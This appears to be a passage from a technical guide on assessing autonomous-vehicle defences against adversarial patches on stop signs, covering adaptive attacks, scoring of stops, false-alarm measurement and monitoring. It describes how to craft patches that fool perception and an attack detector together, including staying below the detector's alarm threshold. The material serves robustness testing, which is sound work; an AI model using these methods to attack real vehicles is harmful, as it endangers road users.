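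*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its team attacked thirteen defences. For each defence, they read the paper for reasons it might fail, studied the code, wrote a new objective for the attack to optimise, and revised it after each attempt.

#### Fooling perception and the detector together

A patch that fools perception but sets off the alarm in time is no use to someone who wants the vehicle to run the stop sign. The attack has to search for a patch *P* that minimises both risks at once, for example by minimising the average of

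*E*(*P*) + *c*·*A*(*P*)

over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Here *E* is perception's confidence that it sees the stop sign, *A* is the detector's alarm score, and *c* sets the balance between them.

The average should include only the part of the approach where an alarm would still be in time. At 30 mph and 4 m/s², the vehicle must start braking 22.5 metres from the line, so an alarm at 15 metres comes too late for it to stop there. If testers require the patch to stay undetected all the way to the sign, they make the attack needlessly hard and overestimate the detector. Similarly, if the detector needs three flags in a row to raise an alarm, the patch can cause flags as long as it never causes three in a row.

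The obvious objective sometimes fails for technical reasons. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the detector that randomly switches off parts of the network did badly because no value of *c* gave a workable balance. When they instead attacked the average of many such networks, they fooled the detector 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower. False alarms in 1% of frames would still be far too many for a vehicle on the road, so an assessor should ask for the detection rate at the threshold the vehicle will use.

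#### Effort and signs of a weak evaluation

The report on the attack should list the person-days, computing time, optimisation steps, restarts and number of printed patches, and include a plot of the best success rate against effort. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, an attacker who put in more effort would probably succeed more often.

Testers should score the best attack for each site rather than the average across attacks. Suppose one patch works only on shaded signs and another only on sunlit ones, and half the signs are in shade. Each patch succeeds on half the signs, but an attacker who checks the light at each sign and picks the matching patch succeeds on all of them.

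Several results suggest that the attack was weak, whatever the detector's quality:

- Attackers who know more do worse than attackers who know less.
- Larger patches don't work better. A patch that covers the whole sign should hide it every time.
- Random patterns work about as well as optimised ones.
- Further optimisation steps make no difference, even though the attack has never succeeded.

Published checklists help with testing, but following one does little to prove that a test was thorough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its own list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that researchers later found that 13 defences published after such guidance appeared were less robust than claimed.

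A better check is to test whether the testers can find a known weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting one in a copy of the defence and running the same attack on that copy. For a vehicle, an engineer outside the test team could make a copy of the detector ignore one particular patch. If the team finds no patch that works against the copy, its failure to find one against the real detector is little evidence that the detector is robust. Finding a patch that works against the copy is only a minimum requirement for the team, because real weaknesses may be harder to find.

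AdROD, a defence from August 2026, is designed to detect objects correctly rather than raise an alarm. It randomly generates new variants of the object detector while the vehicle drives, so an attacker can't know which variants will process the image. AdROD-I runs ten variants all the time. AdROD-II switches them on only in response to a warning sign, when an object the vehicle was tracking vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

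In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) first attacked AdROD-I with a patch designed against an unprotected detector, and the patch succeeded in 19.5% of images. They then gave the attacker the program that generates the variants. Patches designed against two sample variants succeeded in 25.7% of images, but patches designed against ten succeeded in 15.3%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that AdROD is hard to attack, because one patch has to fool many variants.

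That may be right, but it is also the first warning sign in the list, because the informed attacker could have reused the uninformed attacker's patch and got 19.5%. The patches designed against ten variants also worked poorly on the unprotected detector, even though it was one of their targets. They hid the sign in 22% of images, compared with 73% for the original patch. The optimisation may have stopped too early, so an assessor should ask for more steps and restarts before accepting 25.7% as the worst case.

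### Scoring the whole vehicle

*Dynamic Deception* separates model-level tests, which measure only what the network detects, from system-level tests, which check whether a detection error changes how the vehicle drives. An assessor needs both, because an attack with a high success rate in single frames may not affect the vehicle's driving.

In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. Against an unprotected detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. To stop at the sign from 30 mph, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² would have had to start braking before the patch had any effect. The patch could matter much more to a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, which can start braking as late as 4 metres away.

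#### Safe, marginal and missed stops

Wu and colleagues also ran closed-loop simulations of a vehicle approaching a stop sign. The vehicle began to stop once it had detected the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. They scored each approach as a safe stop (entirely before the line), a marginal stop (on the line or slightly beyond it) or a missed stop (no braking for the sign). They also recorded the signed distance to the line, positive for stops before it.

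Without an attack, the vehicle stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patched sign, the unprotected vehicle did rapidly worse as its speed rose. AdROD-I missed no stops at any of these speeds. AdROD-II missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because it had too few frames to start tracking the sign before the sign disappeared. The model clause covers speeds up to 48 km/h, so an assessor would have to extend the test above 40 km/h, where this problem should get worse. The patch used in the simulations was not designed against AdROD, so the results don't show how often an adaptive attack would cause a missed stop.

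Computing power affects the score too. In the main simulations the vehicle updated its perception 20 times a second, but AdROD-I ran at only 5.4 updates a second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. When Wu and colleagues slowed the simulated updates to between 5 and 10 a second, AdROD-I still missed no stops, but AdROD-II missed more at 40 km/h. Tests should use the vehicle's own computer under a realistic load.

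For a detection requirement, the scoring has to include alarms:

| Result of the run | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads the sign and stops just before the line | Pass |
| Raises an alarm in time and stops just before the line at no more than 4 m/s² | Pass |
| Raises an alarm in time but stops past the line or leaves its lane | Fail: unsafe response |
| Raises an alarm too late to stop gently | Fail: late alarm, even if hard braking saves the stop |
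| Stops on or slightly beyond the line without an alarm | Fail: marginal stop |
| Doesn't stop for the sign | Fail: missed stop |
| Stops well before the line, or on the same road with the sign removed | Unnecessary stop |

The signed distance needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A vehicle that overreacts and stops 40 metres before the line has a large measured safety margin, but it is standing in the middle of the road. Three metres would be a sensible starting point for the upper limit.

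If AdROD-II's variants can't find the missing object after a while, it issues a warning that the defence has failed and switches the variants off. A manufacturer could make that warning start a minimal-risk manoeuvre. An assessor would then need to know the warning's timing and false-alarm rate, which Wu and colleagues did not measure.

#### From simulation to the track

Simulators help find bad combinations of speed, light and position, but the simulated patch has to behave like a printed object. *ALLUDE* (2026) explains that researchers often paste the patch onto each image after the simulator has drawn the scene. An error of a few pixels can then make the patch look quite different from one frame to the next. *ALLUDE* warns that this makes attacks seem more effective than they are and defences less effective. However, it could make a detector that looks for inconsistencies over time seem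 more effective than it is, because a flickering patch is easier to detect than a steady one.

Photographs of printed patches avoid that problem. *AdvScene* (2026) describes APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 such images, but notes that fixed images can't show how one patch performs as the viewpoint changes. They are a reasonable first test of the detector, but a poor substitute for testing it as the vehicle approaches a patch.

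Under the EU regulation, simulation can't replace the required physical tests, and manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical ones. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools, according to UN News (2026). The assessor can check whether the simulation matches physical results by repeating a few dozen simulated approaches on the track, including some that failed.

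Wu and colleagues' results show why it matters to test with the real vehicle and camera. In their outdoor test, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. On video from another organisation's vehicle, whose camera had a wider view, patches adapted to that camera succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 frames per patch, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

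Some runs should be on a wet track. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that a vehicle at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt with poor grip. The vehicle can't brake at 4 m/s² on that wet surface, so it would have to recognise signs from further away, approach more slowly or stay off the road when it is this wet. Vassilev and colleagues also found that fog and low sun affected perception most, so the test should include these conditions wherever the operational design domain does.

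Some runs should use a sign that is missing from the vehicle's map. Otherwise the vehicle may stop correctly because of the map, and the testers will learn nothing about its detector. The EU regulation permits changes to map data for testing if they don't affect the results, so the assessor should record these runs separately.

In some tests, the attack should continue or change after the alarm. Testers could place a second patch closer to the line, project a pedestrian beside the road while the vehicle brakes, or switch off the attack halfway through the stop. The vehicle should finish its manoeuvre without swerving, braking sharply for the projected pedestrian or driving off again. The score should depend on where the vehicle ends up and how hard it braked, not on the number of alarms.

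### Counting false alarms in ordinary driving

In silent running, the detector processes live sensor data and records its alarms but can't affect the vehicle. Fifty vehicles driving 12 hours a day would collect 30,000 hours of data in 50 days. Reviewers then look at the recording of each alarm and decide whether there was manipulation, a perception problem or neither.

The test hours must resemble the service the manufacturer plans to offer. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles in continuous service could collect 30,000 hours in 30 hours, but it would drive through only one or two sunrises and probably no snow. Vehicles that repeat the same ten routes pass the same posters thousands of times. The assessor should therefore set minimum hours for each road type, season and lighting condition. The run should also last several months, because a fault that stops the whole fleet at once may appear on only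 a few days a year.

When an alarm is silent, meaning the vehicle did not act on it, testers can recreate the scene in a closed-loop simulator and let the vehicle respond. This shows whether the alarm would have caused an unnecessary stop, since the vehicle might instead have slowed down, resolved the alarm and carried on.

Silent running may also lead reviewers to real patches on signs, which would give regulators a first estimate of how often people attack vehicles. The estimate would be a minimum, because attacks that the detector misses leave no alarm to review.

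If the manufacturer keeps the raw sensor data, it can replay the same drives through a new version of the software. This is open-loop testing, since the recorded vehicle can't react to the new alarms. It is an inexpensive way to spot a version that raises many more false alarms. However, if engineers keep adjusting the detector against the same recordings, they will eventually eliminate false alarms on those recordings but not on other drives, so the assessor should keep some of the drives secret.

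### Look-alikes and triggered stops

Track tests with harmless objects find faults that may take months to appear in silent running. The objects should include stickers, advertisements that show road signs, glare, dirty or damaged signs, and plain sheets of paper. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used grey, white and random-noise patches as controls for its attacks, which would also work well here. If a blank A4 sheet sets off the alarm as often as an adversarial patch does, the detector is responding to the sheet of paper rather than the adversarial pattern.

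The EU regulation has a similar test for objects that a vehicle can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for them. Gentle stops would stay under that limit, so a test with look-alikes should count them too.

These tests can't establish how many needless stops a vehicle makes per hour. If it passes two damaged signs an hour and is allowed one needless stop per 10,000 hours, it may wrongly stop for only one in 20,000 damaged signs. No track test could demonstrate an error rate that low, so testers use the look-alikes to find faults and ordinary driving to measure the rate.

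To test for triggered stops, the team reverses its attack and searches for printed patterns that raise the alarm score as much as possible, whether or not they fool perception. It then places the most effective patterns beside the track, away from any stop sign, and sends several vehicles past one at a time. Under the model clause, only the first may stop. The team should then replace the pattern with a patch that hides a stop sign, to check that the fleet hasn't learned to ignore alarms at that spot.

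Testers should separately record stops that have other causes. PlanFuzz can search for roadside objects that make the planner stop. In *A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated attacker to interfere with another vehicle using only ordinary driving. In preliminary highway tests, it raised the other vehicle's rate of failed trips by 10 percentage points. A detector does not cause those failures, but an operator might be tempted to count triggered alarms among them.

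### Passing the test without being safe

A manufacturer can meet every numerical requirement in the rule and still sell an unsafe or useless vehicle. Some ways of doing this are deliberate cheating, but others could result from engineers working in good faith to improve whatever the test measures.

| How the vehicle passes | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|
| It stops at anything that resembles a junction | Stops on the same approach with the sign removed |
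| It drives so slowly that every alarm is in time | Approach speed compared with ordinary traffic on the same road |
| Its operational design domain excludes rain, dusk or temporary signs | Share of planned trips that the vehicle can complete, and stops caused by leaving the domain |
| Engineers tuned its detector to published patches | Detection rate for new patches, made after the software freeze, compared with published ones |
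| It recognises clean signs late, which delays the start of the time limit | Recognition distance for clean signs compared with earlier versions and other vehicles |
| It collected its quiet hours on easy roads | Hours by road, weather and light compared with the planned service |
| It ignores alarms after several harmless ones | Detection rate immediately after a series of triggered alarms |
| It records false attack alarms as stops for poor visibility | Independent review of a random sample of all stops |
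| It behaves differently on a test track | Results from an unfamiliar site, with the same software as customers' vehicles |

A manufacturer is right to narrow the operational design domain by keeping its vehicles off roads where they can't detect attacks. But if a vehicle reaches the edge of that domain several times a day and stops each time, those stops harm other traffic just as false alarms do.

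The measurements work only if the assessor can depart from the manufacturer's test plan. A proposal for the UN rules, SAE's *ADS* (2026), would let an assessor ask for evidence on scenarios that the manufacturer left out and vary the ones the manufacturer tested. The extra tests would follow agreed protocols, which should specify the patch size, speed and safety precautions but not reveal the patterns in advance.

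### Monitoring and retesting

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure after release. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles in continuous service drives 24,000 hours a day, so at the permitted rate it would make an average of 2.4 unnecessary stops a day. If the stops were independent, eight or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in ten months. An operator could therefore treat eight in a day as a signal to investigate, or to withdraw a software update released that morning. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), draft guidance to the UN rules, includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences, and a threshold for attack alarms would fit in these templates.

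Missed attacks are harder to find because they raise no alarm. Operators can look for mapped signs that several vehicles suddenly fail to recognise. Authorities can also put test patches on closed roads and send ordinary fleet vehicles past them.

Not every update needs the full test:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Perception network, detector or alarm threshold | A new adaptive attack, replay of the secret drives and a short track test |
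| Camera, lens or image processing | Everything, because old recordings no longer match what the vehicle sees |
| Planner, brakes or response to alarms | Whole-vehicle tests, including triggered stops |
| Wider operational design domain | Silent running and track tests in the new conditions |
| New type of attack within the threat model | The attack tests, even if the vehicle hasn't changed |
| Software with no effect on driving | Nothing, if the manufacturer can show that it is separate |

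A small change to the network can invalidate earlier attack results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a modified defence as a new one, which needs an attack designed with knowledge of the modification. By contrast, the Netherlands' proposal for regulating AI through manufacturers' processes aims, among other things, to avoid re-approval of model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

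The Dutch concern is reasonable, because if a manufacturer updates its network every month and silent running takes 50 days, no version will finish the test. The manufacturer could instead run the replay and a standard set of adaptive attacks on every version, while the authority repeats the full attack on versions it selects without notice. EU rules already require the record of each minimal-risk manoeuvre to identify the software version, so investigators can count unnecessary stops for each version.
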